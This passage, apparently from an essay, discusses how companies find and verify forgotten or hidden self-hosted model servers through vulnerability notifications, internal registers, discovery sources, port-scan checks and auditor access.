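Heartbleed was unusually famous, so a warning about a forgotten model server may have less effect. *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), by Li, Durumeric and colleagues, covered more ordinary problems, including exposed industrial control systems and IPv6 services that a firewall should probably have blocked. Detailed emails sent directly to a network's registered contacts worked best, but most recipients still did nothing, and reminders didn't help.

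Both studies predate the spread of self-hosted language models, but the months-old markers on open Ollama servers suggest that many of the servers' owners aren't paying attention either. For a rented machine, the registered contact is often the hosting company, which then has to pass on the message.

In the Heartbleed experiment, warnings led to about 13 extra fixes for every 100 machines. A working firewall rule keeps strangers out even if nobody reads the warning emails, so losing those warnings is a weak reason to leave a particular server exposed. The loss of public knowledge is a stronger concern. As more of the careful owners hide their servers, outside researchers will see mainly the careless owners' servers and will have to rely on companies' own accounts of the rest.

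### Services missing from the owner's own list

A company's security team can also lose track of hidden services. Many teams look for forgotten systems by scanning their own public addresses or searching Censys and Shodan. Suppose a data scientist installs a model server, connects it to an approved overlay and later leaves the company. An outside scan won't find the server, so it may go without updates for years, and former colleagues may keep access they no longer need.

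Griffiths is right that a closed firewall keeps strangers from reaching services the team doesn't know about, but it also removes one of the ways the team might have found those services.

The remedy is an internal register. For each service, it should record a named owner, the machine, the software and its version, the data the service can reach, and who may connect and by which route. Each entry should also have a date by which the owner must confirm that the service is still needed. People forget to register services, so the team has to compare the register with other records.

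| Where to look | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scan from outside | Exposed services | Hidden services |
| Scan from inside each network segment | Servers with private addresses | Programs that listen only on loopback |
| Cloud accounts | Hosted models and private endpoints | Office machines and personal accounts |
| Overlay's list of services | Services with approved connectors | Unapproved tunnels |
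| Logs of outgoing connections | Tunnels, including unapproved ones | Services that never connect out |
| Management software on each machine | Programs that listen only on loopback | Machines without the software |

Two of these sources can give a rough estimate of how many services both have missed. For example, an internal scan might find 40 model services while the cloud and overlay records together list 30, with 24 appearing in both. The records then contain 24 of the scan's 40, or 60%. If they contain the same share of all the company's services, the total is 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. The two sources list 46 between them, so about four are still unknown. The real number is probably higher, because a service missing from one source is more likely to be missing from the other.

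### Testing that nothing answers

The team should also test whether the service is hidden by probing all 65,536 ports on each public IPv4 and IPv6 address from a machine outside all the company's networks. At 1,000 probes a second, this takes 66 seconds per address. The ZMap team estimates that a single probe misses about 2% of listening machines. Sending two probes reduces this to 0.04% if the losses are independent, but a network fault could easily drop both.

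A scan may also find nothing because the test is broken, for instance if a hosting company blocks scans. The tester should first open a harmless port at the same address, confirm that the scanner finds it, and close it again.

A port scan isn't enough to test services that share a public front end, such as hosted models and tunnels. For these, the tester has to request each service by name, with a valid key, from outside the permitted network. The names should come from certificate logs as well as the company's register.

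An MCP server that admits only Anthropic's addresses needs a different test, because it won't answer a scan from a rented machine whether or not it requires a login. With the security team's permission, an employee can try adding the server to a personal Claude account, which connects from the same addresses as the company's account. The attempt should fail at sign-in. The team should repeat all these tests after any change to the firewall, DNS or tunnels. It can also sign up for Shadowserver's free reports on its own addresses as a second check.

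### Letting auditors in by name

Those who favour hiding reply that an inspection doesn't require a public address. The company can give an auditor an identity that expires after two weeks, let it connect to the services under review, and log every request. An authorised auditor can learn much more than a scan would reveal, including the server's settings and which employees have access.

The weakness is that the company chooses the auditor and lists the services to check. Shadowserver scans without the owner's permission, so it can find an exposed server that the owner has forgotten or would rather not mention. An auditor who can reach only the listed services won't find any others. The company can partly make up for this by letting the auditor scan its internal network and read its cloud accounts and connection logs, but then it has to trust an outsider with far more access than a public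 scanner has.
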